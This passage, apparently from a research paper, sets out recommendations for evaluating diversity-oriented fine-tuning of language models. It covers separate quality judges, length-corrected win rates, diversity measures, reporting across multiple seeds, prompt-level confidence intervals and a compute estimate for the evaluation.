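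3. Score quality and diversity on the same answers. The judge of quality should not be the reward model from training, and win rates need a correction for length.
4. Report one measure of wording and one of content, for all answers and again for acceptable answers only, along with average answer length. Check the content measure with a second embedding model or a count of functionally different answers.
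5. Train with several seeds and report every run, including those that failed. Show reward, KL divergence, answer length and, for DPO-like methods, the log-probability of chosen answers over the course of training.
6. Give confidence intervals for differences between models, resampling whole prompts rather than single answers, and show the spread over seeds separately.

Janiak and colleagues already resample prompts, and *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) reports NoveltyBench scores with 95% intervals over five seeds. Five seeds give an interval about half as wide as three do. If scores from separate runs have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval for their average is about ±5 points with three seeds and ±2.5 with five.

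Evaluating seven models (three seeds each of the method and the baseline, plus the reference model) on 600 prompts with 16 answers per prompt requires 67,200 answers before the temperature sweep. DARLING's chat training generated about 800,000 answers for a single model, so for online methods the evaluation would add less than a tenth to the answers one training run already generates. Training the extra seeds would take far more compute than the evaluation.
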